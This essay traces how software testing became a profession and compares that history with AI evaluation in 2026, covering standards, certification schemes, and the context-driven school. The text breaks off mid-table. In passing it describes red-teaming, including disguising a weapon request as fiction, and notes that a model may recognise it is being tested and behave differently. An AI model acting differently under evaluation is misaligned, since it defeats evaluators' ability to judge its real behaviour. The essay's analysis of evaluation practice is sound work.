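# How Software Testing Became a Profession, and What That Suggests for AI Evaluators

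## How testing became separate work, and what AI evaluators do

Software testing means running or examining a program to find out how its behaviour differs from what people want. In the first decade of electronic computing, hardly anyone did this as a job. The person who wrote a program also checked and fixed it, and called all of this debugging. Between the late 1950s and the late 1980s, testing gained its own teams, books, conferences and consultancies. Document standards and certificates appeared in the same period or soon after, but the field never introduced a licence to practise.

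AI evaluation is a younger field than software testing. Evaluators measure what an AI system can do, tends to do, or does under attack, to inform decisions such as whether to release it. In 2026 they are writing their first shared guidance and arguing over several things that software testers argued over in the 1970s and 1980s. Whether the history of testing can guide them depends largely on details, starting with what the terms mean.

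### The vocabulary, on one small program

Glenford Myers, then at IBM, opened *The Art of Software Testing* (1979) by asking readers to write the test cases needed for a small program and then check how well they had done. The program reads three whole numbers as the lengths of a triangle's sides and prints "scalene" if no two sides are equal, "isosceles" if two are, and "equilateral" if all three are. Testers know the puzzle well from Myers's book, but it is a little older. *The Software Testing Timeline*, an annotated chronology by Testing References, traces it back through a 1972 talk by Fred Gruenberger to a book by the mathematician Richard Hamming.

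Suppose a program classifies triangles by their side lengths, but the programmer forgot to compare the first side with the third. The program correctly labels 3, 3, 4 "isosceles" but wrongly labels 3, 4, 3 "scalene". Entering 3, 4, 3 and noticing the wrong answer is *testing*. *Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software*, a survey of the field by Adrion, Branstad and Cherniavsky (1982), described program testing as executing software on representative data and comparing the actual results with the expected ones. *Debugging*, in today's usage, is the next step of working out that a comparison is missing and adding it. The debugging requires someone who can read the code, but the testing does not.

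A *test oracle* is whatever a tester uses to judge whether an observed result is right, such as a specification or a trusted calculation. For the triangle program, the oracle is the schoolbook definition of isosceles, which is easy to consult. Larger systems seldom have such a convenient oracle. In *SDS Software Testing and Evaluation*, Youngblut, Brykczynski and colleagues (1989) reviewed methods for testing the software of the missile shield that the United States was then planning. They listed the lack of effective oracles among the field's problems and noted that nobody would be able to run a full-scale operational test of such a system in the usual way.

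If a user enters 1, 2, 3, the program prints "scalene", which is correct by the description above because no two of the numbers are equal. But no such triangle exists, since the two shorter sides together are only as long as the longest. On this input the program passes *verification*, which means checking it against its specification, but for a carpenter cutting roof timbers it fails *validation*, which means checking it against the need it is supposed to serve. The fault is in the specification, which leaves out the case where the numbers cannot form a triangle. Adrion and colleagues thought such omissions especially harmful and especially hard to find. It makes sense that they are hard to find, because a tester who works only from the specification has no reason to look for what is missing from it.

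*Quality assurance*, or QA, is the wider work of making and checking software so that it meets its requirements. For the triangle program, it might include having a second person read the specification before anyone writes code, and rerunning all the old tests after every repair. In many companies, though, QA is the name of the testing department, and a "QA engineer" may only do testing.

### From Baker to the first testing conference

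Histories of software testing usually start with a book review. In *Reviews and Descriptions of Tables and Books* (1957), Charles Baker of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reviewed a new programming textbook by Daniel McCracken. He liked it, but complained that McCracken had failed to separate two phases of checking a program. Baker used "debugging" to mean making sure that the program did what the coder meant it to do, and "testing" to mean making sure that it solved the problem it was supposed to solve. Testing, he wrote, was "often woefully neglected, even by experienced programmers."

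Baker drew the line between debugging and testing in a slightly different place than modern writers do. The programmer who forgot to compare the first side with the third had surely meant to, so catching that mistake would have been debugging in Baker's sense. Catching the problem with sides of 1, 2 and 3 would have been testing, which makes his "testing" close to what later writers called validation. He separated the two tasks but still expected the same coder to do both.

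Separate testers appeared almost at once, at least in one place. Gerald "Jerry" Weinberg (2016), in *The Changing Role of Software Testers*, recalled a test group drawn from the best programmers on Project Mercury, the first American programme to put people into space, "around 1958". Testing References lists it under 1958 as the first software test team, without qualification, though Weinberg called it only the first he knew of. The date is also uncertain. According to NASA, its head approved the project only on 7 October 1958, so a team at work that year would have had to assemble within twelve weeks. Weinberg's account is one participant's memory, recorded nearly six decades later. IBM did something similar around 1960, when its executives had the departments that tested its machines test programs as well.

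By the late 1960s software had become a recognised problem. In October 1968 a conference at Garmisch, Germany, sponsored by NATO's Science Committee, popularised the phrases "software engineering" and "software crisis". The organisers chose "software engineering" as a provocation, to suggest that software ought to have the theoretical foundations and practical disciplines of the older branches of engineering, which it lacked. Testing was a minor topic. One working paper, a planning checklist for managers by Robert Bemer, had a chapter on quality assurance. One of its questions was whether anyone had tested that the product was the most useful one for the customer, as well as that it matched its functional specification. Baker had drawn the same distinction eleven years earlier.

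In June 1972, the University of North Carolina held a three-day symposium at Chapel Hill devoted to software testing. William Hetzel edited the papers into a book, *Program Test Methods* (1973). Its large annotated bibliography shows that a literature on testing already existed by then.

Myers wrote in 1976 that the goal of testers is to make the program fail, and he built a whole approach on that idea in his 1979 book, which Testing References describes as the first devoted to software testing alone. He defined testing as executing a program with the intent of finding errors, in opposition to the common view that a test shows that a program works. He gave a psychological reason: people tend to reach the goals they set themselves. Someone who sets out to show that the triangle program works will drift, without any dishonesty, towards inputs on which it does, such as (3, 4, 5), (5, 5, 5) and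 (3, 3, 4). Someone who sets out to break it will try the equal sides in every position, then (1, 2, 3), zeros, negative numbers, and two numbers where the program expects three.

Myers concluded that a test succeeds when it exposes an error, and that a test that finds nothing has usually wasted the tester's time. His challenge came with fourteen questions for readers to score their own list of cases. The last was whether they had written down the expected output for each case as well as the input, which made specifying the oracle a routine part of writing a test. He reported that experienced professional programmers scored 7.8 on average. Myers, Badgett and colleagues (2004) published a second edition of *The Art of Software Testing* 25 years after the first.

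Saker (1990), in *Software Testing*, a report for clients of the British consultancy Butler Cox, agreed that finding errors is a useful by-product of testing but objected to the definition because it made this the sole purpose. He thought that staff with no other aim would not usually test well, and that managers would lose a chance to see how a project was going. Saker argued instead, crediting the leading practitioners of the day, that testing exists to give management information about the quality of the system, and that management then decides what to do. The definition of AI evaluation is much closer to this view than to Myers's picture of a tester out to break things.

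Conferences for practitioners began in the 1980s. The Pacific Northwest Software Quality Conference, by its own account, first met on 26 September 1983 at a Hewlett-Packard site in Corvallis, Oregon, with thirteen speakers, all from the West Coast. Testing References places it in Portland a year earlier, so some of these dates may be only approximate. The first conference specifically for the testing industry followed in Washington in 1984. William Hetzel, who had edited the Chapel Hill papers, and David Gelperin jointly chaired its programme for the first six years, and in 1986 they founded a company, Software Quality Engineering.

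### Gelperin and Hetzel's five periods

Most short histories of testing that divide it into periods use the periods from Gelperin and Hetzel's 1988 paper, *The Growth of Software Testing*.

| Years | Period | Aim of checking a program |
|---|---|---|
| To 1956 | Debugging-oriented | Get the program to run; testing is not yet a separate idea |
| 1957–1978 | Demonstration-oriented | Show that the program does what it should |
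| 1979–1982 | Destruction-oriented | Find errors by trying to make the program fail |
| 1983–1987 | Evaluation-oriented | Assess quality at every stage of development |
| From 1988 | Prevention-oriented | Keep faults from arising, partly by designing tests early |

Publications mark the boundaries between the periods. The second begins with Baker's review and the third with Myers's book. The fourth begins with a 1983 United States federal guideline on validation, verification and testing throughout the software life cycle. The fifth begins in the year Gelperin and Hetzel published their own article.

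Two participants reconstructed this history, and they had a stake in it because it leads up to the approach they were promoting. They were business partners, and the 1986 proceedings of the Pacific Northwest Software Quality Conference list both at the same office in Jacksonville, Florida. At the 1987 testing conference in Washington, their company's lapel pin carried the motto "Test, then code", which summarizes the prevention idea. They may still have been right about the direction of expert opinion. Saker, who had no obvious reason to flatter them, told a compatible story two years later, in which the accepted purpose of testing moved from showing that a system works, to finding errors, to informing managers.

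The scheme does not describe what most programmers were doing, and a good part of the trade was still in the debugging period in 1990. *Debugging Techniques* (Lauesen, 1979), a journal article published in the supposed first year of the destruction period, still began with the words "Debugging (or program testing)", ignoring the distinction Baker had drawn between the two. A decade later Youngblut and colleagues judged the gap between the best known methods and ordinary practice to be wider in testing than in any other area of software engineering. Saker found that 40 per cent of the organisations in Butler Cox's membership programme did no formal testing, and that only about 20 per cent knew what their testing cost. These firms paid for advice on software development, so the rest of British industry was probably no better.

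### How far testing got towards being a profession

Sociologists have two well-known ways of thinking about how an occupation becomes a profession, and testing looks rather different through each.

In *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, Wilensky (1964) examined the histories of eighteen occupations and found a typical order of events. People first begin to do the work full time. Then someone sets up training, which later moves into universities. Practitioners form an association, which campaigns for a law restricting the work or the title to licensed people and eventually adopts a formal code of ethics. Researchers still use this sequence. For example, *Can Professionalization Alleviate Job Burnout in Construction Workers in China?* applies it to construction workers. Wilensky expected very few occupations to reach the standing of medicine or law.

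Testing clearly took the first step. The Mercury group made a start, and by 2009 Microsoft alone employed more than 10,000 testers. Testers also formed associations, though late. A British specialist group began in 1989 with 29 people at its first meeting, and Swedish and Dutch societies followed in 1995 and 1997. BCS's *The Tester* (2014) records that the British group was still holding conferences in its anniversary year. Testing only partly took the training step. Testers could buy courses, and from 1998 European testers could sit an examination, but companies and examining bodies did most of the teaching, and a university school of testing never became the usual route into the job.

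Nobody needs a licence to test software. The wider attempt to license American software engineers collapsed when NCEES, the council behind the country's engineering exams, discontinued its software engineering exam, in a notice that *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022) cites. For ethics, testers mostly borrowed from codes written for computing in general, such as the Association for Computing Machinery's extensive one. *Using Ethical Reasoning to Amplify the Reach and Resonance of Professional Codes* treats professional codes as central to how disciplines form, but without a licence to take away, a code has little force against a tester who ignores it. On a generous count, testing completed two of Wilensky's five steps, half-completed two more, and missed licensing, which gives a profession its legal power.

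Andrew Abbott, in *The System of Professions* (1988), thought that sequences of this kind left out the most important process, which is competition between occupations for control of tasks. He called this control jurisdiction. In his view, an occupation wins jurisdiction by persuading employers, the public and sometimes legislators that its kind of knowledge is the right kind for the problem, and can lose it if a rival persuades them instead. *Legitimating the Role of a New Profession in a Marketised Healthcare System* uses Abbott's account to study hospital social workers in China, whose authority depends on acceptance by other professions as much as by patients.

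Abbott's account fits Weinberg's recollections better than a story of step-by-step progress does. After Mercury, Weinberg wrote, several IBM projects copied the test group, but over the years managers filled such groups with people who were not programmers, largely because they were cheaper. He often heard managers say they could train monkeys to bang on the keys. Managers had stopped believing that testing required special knowledge, though the programs were no easier to test, and skilled people lost their claim to the work as a result. Weinberg thought opinion had slowly recovered since. A tester who commented under his post was less optimistic, having heard from others that once the tests were automated "we won't need you at all".

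In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1980), Wilensky looked back on his article and picked out its most original point, that an occupation can claim exclusive control only if its knowledge is neither so vague that laymen think they already have it nor so narrow that someone can easily program it. Testing has had trouble with both conditions, because some managers believed that anyone could do it and some tool-makers believed that a script could.

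### What AI evaluators do in 2026

An AI evaluator is a person or organisation that evaluates AI systems, inside or outside the company that built them. Evaluators do three main kinds of work, and some do all three.

Capability tests measure what a model can do. An evaluator might give a model a few hundred programs with known security flaws, let it use the tools a human expert would use, and count how many flaws it exploits. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is called a benchmark. Much of the skill is in elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance by improving its instructions and tools and allowing more attempts. In red-teaming, the evaluator plays the attacker and tries to make the system do what its developer has forbidden, for instance by disguising a request for help with a weapon as a scene in a novel. Auditors of company practice, by contrast, may never use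 the model. They read the developer's safety policy, interview its staff, and check whether the promised tests took place and whether anyone had the power to act on the results.

Many of these people work for the developers. Others work for non-profit groups such as METR in the United States, commercial firms, universities, or government institutes. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a report from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a network that links government institutes in nine countries and the European Union. The network began in 2024, and in 2026 it met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice document. The document is for third-party evaluators, who are neither the developer nor the customer. It covers how to define an objective and choose suitable benchmarks, keep results comparable, approach elicitation, keep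 logs, and find errors in the evaluator's own set-up.

A tester from the 1980s would recognise much of this. Evaluators run a system on chosen inputs and compare its output with some standard. Red-teaming is close to what Myers recommended, including the idea that a test succeeds when it breaks the system. Singapore's institute has written for the network about testing whole AI systems rather than the models inside them, and in 1990 Saker made a similar distinction between testing single modules and testing the complete system. French officials, writing on how to ration scarce time and access, advise evaluators to establish first what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change it. Saker gave managers much the same advice. The audits are closer to quality assurance in the broad sense than to testing.

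The first difference is the oracle. Everyone can agree that "scalene" is the wrong answer to 3, 4, 3. When a model exploits 40 flaws out of 200, the evaluator can check each exploit, but no specification sets a right total. The score becomes good or bad news only once a company or a government has decided how much capability is too much. Repeating a test also matters in a new way, because a language model may answer the same question differently on each run, while the triangle program always gives the same answer. The model's performance also shifts with settings such as how long the evaluator lets it reason. The network's guidance therefore covers these settings and the scoring rules, since without them two evaluators can test the same model and publish figures that nobody can compare.

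Publishing tests creates risks for AI evaluators that software testers rarely had to consider. Myers could print his test cases with little risk of harm. If an evaluator prints benchmark questions, they can end up in the next model's training data and raise its score even if its ability has not improved. Questions about pathogens or break-ins may also help readers who want to cause harm. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about aims and methods, while withholding dangerous datasets and working attacks. Unlike Myers's triangle program, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

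Large models are also harder to repair. A tester who reports that 3, 4, 3 fails can expect a programmer to find and add the missing comparison. A large model has no equivalent line of code to fix. Its developer can train it further or put a filter around it, but someone then has to test it again, because the change may have moved the problem elsewhere.

On Wilensky's scale, AI evaluation has full-time workers, but little else is settled. The network's members are government institutes, so it is not an association that individual evaluators can join. Wilensky's remark about knowledge may matter more than his scale. Running a fixed benchmark is narrow enough to automate, and calling a system "safe" is vague enough that anyone can claim to do it. Elicitation seems to fall between the two because it is part written method and part knack, which would make it the most likely basis for a claim to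 special expertise. In Abbott's terms, the contest is open, because machine-learning researchers, security testers, auditors and civil servants can all claim that the task is naturally theirs.

Testers have disagreed for decades about what makes testing good. Most of their views fall under four positions, each of which now has a counterpart among people who write about AI evaluation. The first is that good testing comes from common standards, which give testers shared terms, documents and a body of knowledge they can be examined on. The second is that testing is skilled investigation, and its quality depends far more on the person doing it than on any document. The third is that independence matters most, because people who built a system, or whose pay depends on it, are badly placed to find its faults. The fourth is that testing works best as part of development, done continually by the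 people who write the code or by others working alongside them.

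## The case for common standards and certified testers

The case for common standards usually starts with the customer, who pays for testing she did not watch. Suppose a company hires someone to test the triangle program. A careless tester enters three easy cases and truthfully reports that every test passed. A careful tester, who tries to break the program as Myers advised, would send the same report if the program had no faults. So the customer cannot tell from a clean report alone whether the program is good or the testing was poor.

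In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how this kind of ignorance can drive good products out of a market, using second-hand cars as his example. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer a middling price for all of them. Owners of good cars then decline to sell, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale and, in turn, the price buyers will offer. Careful testing takes longer and costs more than careless testing, so it could be driven out in the same way.

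Supporters of common standards and certification want to give customers a basis for judging testers and their work. With a shared vocabulary, customers can specify what they are ordering. If testers follow a minimum process, they leave records that customers, or someone they trust, can inspect afterwards. Customers can also learn something about a tester from a certificate before the work begins. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) is the largest certifier of testers, and its mission statement in *Who We Are* includes providing "a reference point against which the effectiveness of testing services can be evaluated". Its American board, ASTQB, argues that certification is useful in hiring. According to its *Top 10 Software Testing Certifications for 2026*, employers complain that candidates exaggerate their skills, and they want proof before they interview anyone.

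### What the standards require

IEEE 829, which the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 1983, is a standard for test documents. David Gelperin, later Hetzel's business partner, led the group that wrote it. It describes eight documents, which for the triangle program might look like this:

| Document | Content for the triangle program |
|---|---|
| Test plan | Scope, approach, staff, schedule, risks and pass criteria |
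| Test design specification | How to test one feature, such as the isosceles rule |
| Test case specification | Input 3, 4, 3; expected output "isosceles" |
| Test procedure specification | The steps for running the cases |
| Test item transmittal report | Which version of the program the testers received, and from whom |
| Test log | What happened during the run, in order of time |
| Test incident report | The program printed "scalene" for 3, 4, 3 |
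| Test summary report | The results, and a judgement of the program based on them |

The IEEE 829 test plan has sixteen headings. One is for features that will not be tested, and it is probably more useful to a customer than most of the others, because the tester has to record omissions that would not show in a clean report. The standard does not specify how many tests to run or how to choose them, and each organisation decides which of the eight documents a project needs. A careless tester could fill in all eight for three weak test cases, but the customer could then read those cases and judge them.

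In 2013 IEEE and the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, began publishing a much broader series, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119. Part 1 covers concepts and vocabulary, Part 2 the test process, and Part 3, which replaced IEEE 829, test documents. Part 4, on techniques for designing tests, followed in 2015. Part 5, published in 2016, covers keyword-driven testing, in which testers build cases from named actions that a tool can carry out. Part 11, a technical report from 2020, offers guidance on testing AI systems but sets no requirements.

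Part 2 divides testing into three levels. An organisation first writes a policy and general rules for all its testing. Each project then plans its own testing around the main risks, monitors progress and closes the work down. At the lowest level, testers design test cases, prepare the equipment and data, run the cases and report incidents. BSI's *ISO/IEC/IEEE NP 29119-2 Software and systems engineering*, a proposal to revise this part, gives its scope as any organisation, project or way of developing software.

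Part 4 also gives testers a common way to state how much they have covered. For each technique, the tester lists the items that need covering and calculates

coverage = (items tested ÷ items identified) × 100%.

One technique, equivalence partitioning, divides the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike. A tester might list four groups for the triangle program: scalene, isosceles, equilateral and invalid. Testing one example from each group gives 100 per cent coverage, but it misses the fault if the isosceles example is (3, 3, 4). Another tester who splits isosceles triangles into three groups, one for each position of the unequal side, will also report 100 per cent but will find the fault. The customer can compare the two figures only if she also sees both lists of groups.

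An organisation can claim full or tailored conformance. For full conformance with Part 2, it must show that it has met every requirement, which means every sentence containing "shall". For tailored conformance, it chooses a subset of the processes and records its reasons for leaving out the rest. Part 4 is looser, because an organisation may claim conformance for a single technique. ISO issues no certificates, so a customer who reads "conforms to 29119" still has to ask which parts the organisation followed, how much of them, and who checked.

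The proposal to revise Part 2 described the standard as "now widely used in industry", but BSI's page has no figures to support this, and the people who wanted to revise the standard had good reason to view it favorably. Many testers opposed the series outright and petitioned against it in 2014.

### From a British exam to a million certificates

*ISTQB Certifications Under the Lens* (Garousi, Keleş and colleagues, 2026) traces certificates for individual testers to 1998, when the British Computer Society's Information Systems Examination Board (ISEB) introduced a Foundation exam. Testers from several countries founded ISTQB in Edinburgh in 2002, though the organisation now gives its starting date as 1998, presumably counting from the British exam. ISTQB's syllabus descends from ISEB's. The revision history in *Certified Tester Foundation Level Syllabus* (Cerquozzi, Decoutere and colleagues,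 2024) starts with an ISEB version of February 1999, followed by a German version of 2003 and the first ISTQB version of July 2005.

The scheme has three levels. Everyone starts with Foundation. Advanced certificates cover jobs such as test analyst and test manager, and Expert certificates cover managing tests and improving the test process. A Specialist stream offers certificates for testing products such as cars, games and gambling machines. Garousi and colleagues counted 23 certificates in all. National member boards translate the syllabuses, approve training companies and arrange the exams. Holders also accept a code of ethics with eight principles, whose headings follow those of an existing code for software engineers.

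The Foundation exam has 40 multiple-choice questions. Candidates have an hour and need 26 correct answers to pass. The syllabus allots about nineteen hours of teaching across its chapters, with roughly a third for analysing what to test and designing the cases, and twenty minutes for test tools. Short sections cover exploratory testing, the independence of testers and making quality the whole team's job, so candidates will at least have heard of the rival views of what makes testing good.

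Garousi and colleagues report that by May 2025 ISTQB had run over 1.4 million exams and issued more than 1.2 million certificates in over 130 countries. ISTQB's home page lists slightly different totals for the same month, 1.5 million exams and more than 1.1 million certificates. Depending on which pair is right, about 73% or 86% of exams led to a certificate. Rough estimates put the number of testers worldwide at five to nine million. Since some people hold several certificates and others have left the trade, at most about a quarter of working testers can have one.

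No other way of recognising testers has spread nearly as far. Its popularity shows that employers and testers find the certificate worth paying for, but does not show whether its holders test better. Researchers have studied that question separately.

### The same case for AI evaluation

In 2026 the American non-profit group Fathom, which campaigns for independent checks on AI, described the customer's problem in AI evaluation. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, sympathised with his clients: "They can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work." He said that evaluators' online profiles sound impressive but do not show whether they have ever done such work. Large companies therefore tend to call one of a few well-known names.

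Customers of AI evaluators also face the problem that the test they need may not exist yet. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she helps to define what "good" means in every engagement. One client in the car industry worried that an AI system would distract drivers. No benchmark covered that, so her company had to invent a test. A custom test may serve that client well, but nobody can compare its result with another firm's.

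Fathom wanted to borrow four things from other assurance professions: rules on independence, agreed expectations of what an evaluation includes, accreditation for firms together with certificates for individuals, and clear legal liability. Its models were financial auditing and product safety marks, and it acknowledged their limits. An auditor examines a fixed set of books and a toaster works the same way every day, but an AI system may change from one month to the next. Chowdhury wanted a standard to set the goals an evaluation has to meet, without prescribing exact tests. IEEE 829 similarly fixed the headings and left the test cases to the tester.

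The British government had reached a similar conclusion the year before. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) uses the term "AI assurance" for measuring, evaluating and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy, including AI evaluation and audits of company procedures. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the British market at 524 companies, about 12,500 workers and £1.01 billion a year, and said the quality of what they sold was unclear. Certificates in AI assurance existed, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. The department also cited an estimate that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Besides quality, it identified three barriers: a shortage of people with the right mix of skills, developers' reluctance to share information with assessors,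 and too few places to do joint research.

DSIT considered certifying people, certifying methods and accrediting firms, and decided to begin with people. A quality mark for a method, such as a firm's way of auditing for bias, would help customers know what to expect. But the department feared that small firms could not afford it, and pointed to a scheme for security products in which approval takes six months to a year on average. It also thought that certifying methods too early might suggest a consensus where none exists, and would make the methods harder to update. Accreditation, in which UKAS would vouch for a firm's competence, depends on standards for judging the firm, and few existed yet.

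The worry about false consensus applies to exams too, because someone has to decide which answers are correct. DSIT evidently saw this difficulty, as it said it was too early for a professional regulator and asked for a skills framework first. Software testing also certified people early. The British exam came in 1998, fifteen years before ISO published a standard process for testing. But by then testers had forty years of practice and a shelf of textbooks to draw the questions from. AI evaluators have much less to draw on, and some of it goes out of date with each generation of models.

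Interviews with people in the field suggest that a skills framework will be hard to write. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, reported on 15 interviews for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group. The interviewees worked in AI assurance, model evaluation, standards bodies, and training or certification. They broadly agreed that the field needs technical knowledge, a grasp of law and policy, and experience of managing risk. They agreed less about the work itself. Some, particularly those with a background in finance, wanted to reserve the word "audit" for a precisely defined procedure, while others used it as convenient shorthand for clients. Some welcomed standards for the consistency they bring, but others had found that standards narrowed the work in practice.

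Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common each opinion is, but they are enough to show that the vocabulary is unsettled. Most interviewees also doubted that one person could be expert in all three areas and thought that a team should do the work, which is a problem for anyone planning to certify individuals. Groves and colleagues therefore recommended certificates in separate tracks, and noted that a firm seeking accreditation might have to show that its staff together cover the whole range. They also warned that certification was no "silver bullet". If competence belongs to the team, a customer needs to know about the firm as well as its staff, but DSIT has postponed the accreditation that would provide this information.

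In June 2026 the government launched a consortium, led by BCS (formerly the British Computer Society), to start on the roadmap. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the founding members include UKAS, the standards body BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute. They have a year to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assessors need from developers. A certificate is to come later, and techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) named AI auditing as the likely starting point. In September 2026, techUK's *One year on* still listed the lack of an agreed skills framework and of a professional body among the field's problems.

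### The AI testing certificates already on sale

Testers can already get a certificate in testing AI. ISTQB approved its first syllabus on the subject in October 2021, to replace three that other groups had been selling, and released a second version in April 2026. *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026) requires accredited courses to include at least 19.5 hours of teaching. About two-fifths of that time goes to explaining AI and machine learning. The rest covers acceptance criteria, checks on training data, tests of the trained model, and large language models, including red-teaming.

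Several of the techniques work without an oracle. In metamorphic testing, for example, the tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, and checks whether it does. Changing the order of a triangle's sides should never change its type. A program that calls 3, 3, 4 "isosceles" and 3, 4, 3 "scalene" must be wrong about at least one of them, and the tester can see this without knowing what either word means. The same method works on a model when nobody has written down the correct answers.

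ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI Testing (CT-AI)* lists an exam of 40 questions in 60 minutes, with a pass mark of 29 points out of 44. The exam has the same form as the Foundation exam, which candidates must already have passed. The syllabus includes practical exercises, such as building a small model and exploring a language model's behaviour, but the exam does not cover them. Candidates may also study on their own instead of taking a course, so someone could earn the certificate without ever having tested an AI system, even though ISTQB promoted the new version by promising that candidates gain practical experience.

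Parts of the syllabus would surprise people who evaluate the most advanced models. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues classify frontier AI as a kind of narrow AI that remains "task-specific", and their example of narrow AI is a face-recognition system that cannot translate languages without retraining. A single language model can translate, write programs and discuss case law without retraining, so the category fits it badly, but candidates must still learn the distinction. None of the section headings mentions elicitation or models that recognise when they are being tested. The certificate seems better suited to someone checking a bank's credit model than to someone deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release.

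Certificates earned under the 2021 syllabus remain valid, and ISTQB's *CT-AI Version 2.0* confirms that holders need not retake the exam. The 2021 syllabus came out a year before ChatGPT, and ISTQB added dedicated material on language models only in the new version. A customer who sees the certificate on a CV therefore has to ask which version it was. She should also check the full name, because since July 2025 ISTQB has sold a separate certificate in Testing with Generative AI, which covers using language models to test ordinary software. The answer to one ASTQB sample question is easy to guess, because the question asks which of four technologies uses deep learning to create new content and lists "Generative AI" as an option.

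Other professions have begun to offer their own credentials. In October 2026, ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors, added one in AI governance (Maundrill, 2026, *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow*). In the same month, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) and AIUC, an AI insurance company, launched a certification for AI systems and agents themselves (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). In Abbott's terms, these groups are competing for the same jurisdiction.

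### Who earns from standards and certificates

Most of those proposing standards and certificates would gain from their adoption. ISTQB is a non-profit association that relies heavily on volunteers, but more than 300 accredited training companies sell courses for its exams, and exam providers charge for sitting them. The AI exam requires a Foundation certificate, so each newcomer has to pay for two exams. BSI sells copies of standards and a service that tests algorithms and datasets. UKAS charges the organisations it accredits. techUK, which leads the consortium's industry group, is a trade association whose members include AI assurance firms.

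BCS has perhaps the most direct interest. Its examination board ran the first testing exam, it offers professional registration, and it had called for AI assurance professionals to be registered before the government chose to begin with people. In *Government launches roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance*, BCS said that its recommendations "feature throughout the Roadmap". It has also published a survey, which the Engineering Council's *Industry news* reported, in which 82 per cent agreed that IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be registered. Accountants would gain from a different choice. In ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), the head of technology policy at the English accountants' institute pointed out that an auditing standard its members know well can already apply to AI assurance, though she left open whether it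 is sufficient.

Fathom and the Ada Lovelace Institute do not sell evaluations, but the three practitioners Fathom quoted all work for firms that do. They may still be right. If Akerlof's reasoning holds for testing, careful evaluators lose business when customers cannot recognise careful work, so they would ask for standards even if they cared only about the quality of evaluation. But a training company with a mediocre course to sell would also ask for standards.

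The same few experts have also worked with several of the bodies involved. Stuart Reid convened the ISO group that wrote 29119 and is a co-author of ISTQB's AI syllabus. Adam Leon Smith helped write one of the three syllabuses that ISTQB replaced in 2021, and then helped write ISTQB's own. He now sits on the British consortium as an independent expert. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and both men plainly know the subject, but it means the British consortium will draw partly on people who have already decided, in an earlier syllabus, what an AI tester ought to know.

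## The case against standards: testing as skilled investigation

In 1999 a group of testers who distrusted general rules for their work named their view context-driven testing. The founders, according to the testing site EvilTester, were James Bach, Brian Marick, Bret Pettichord and Cem Kaner. A standard sets out what a competent tester should generally do, but the founders doubted that anyone could say much about that without first knowing the project.

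### Why the project comes first

Kaner and Bach's *The Seven Basic Principles of the Context-Driven School* argues that the value of any practice depends on its context, so there are good practices but no "best practices". It compares a team writing control software for an aeroplane with a team writing a word processor for the web. For the aeroplane team, correct behaviour is a technical and mathematical matter, a regulator's rules apply, and anything the team does could become evidence in a lawsuit twenty years later. For the word processor team, correct behaviour is whatever wins over users of Microsoft Word, and the contest will be over in twenty months. Testing practices that suit the aeroplane will fail on the word processor, and it would be "criminally negligent" to test the aeroplane software the way the second team tests its word processor.

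So the school doesn't object to documents as such, and a context-driven tester on the aeroplane would write many. Kaner and Bach object to starting with IEEE 829's picture of good documentation and then adapting it. They would start with what the client needs and use the standard as a source of suggestions. The two routes can lead to the same plan, especially since ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 lets an organisation leave processes out if it records its reasons. But a context-driven tester has to justify each document in the plan, rather than each omission from a standard.

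The school's other argument concerns what testers know. *Exploratory Testing*, an essay by James Bach on the website of his company, Satisfice, compares a test to a scientific experiment. A teacher demonstrating that two clear liquids turn blue when mixed already knows the result, but a scientist does not, and uses each result to choose the next experiment. Bach adds that much of a tester's knowledge is tacit, meaning she has never put it into words and perhaps cannot. For example, she may not realise that she expects a window to scroll without flashing strange colours until she sees one flash, and nobody would have written that expectation into a test case.

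This is a good argument against thinking that a document can replace skilled testing, but a weaker one against having documents, since surgeons also rely on tacit knowledge and still use checklists. Bach grants that formal procedures let testers make strong statements about what they have and have not done. He objects largely to the timing, because he thinks the start of a project, when testers know least about the product, is the worst time to finalize the tests.

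### How exploratory testing works

Kaner coined the term "exploratory testing" in the 1980s. O'Reilly's *Essential Elements of Exploratory Testing* quotes James Bach's definition of it as "simultaneous learning, test design, and test execution". A manager could take this to mean typing whatever comes to mind. Jonathan Bach's *Session-Based Test Management* (2000) describes a procedure that he and his brother James devised for a test team they led. Jonathan needed to know each day what the testers had done and to summarize it for managers.

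The unit of work is a session of about ninety minutes without email, meetings or telephone calls. Each session has a charter, a sentence or two on what to test or what kind of problem to look for. The tester chooses the actual tests as she goes, and may leave the charter if she finds something that looks important. She fills in a session sheet with her notes, the bugs she found, questions about the project, and a rough breakdown of her time into testing, investigating bugs and setting up. Afterwards she goes over the sheet with the test manager, who asks what happened, what got in the way and what remains to be done. The answers lead to new charters, which go into a pool for testers to pick from.

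Bach published one of his own sheets from a session on 30 May 2000. He was testing a mapping program supplied on CDs and concentrated on zooming. The table compares his session with a script someone might have written for the same feature.

| | Scripted test (invented) | Bach's exploratory session |
|---|---|---|
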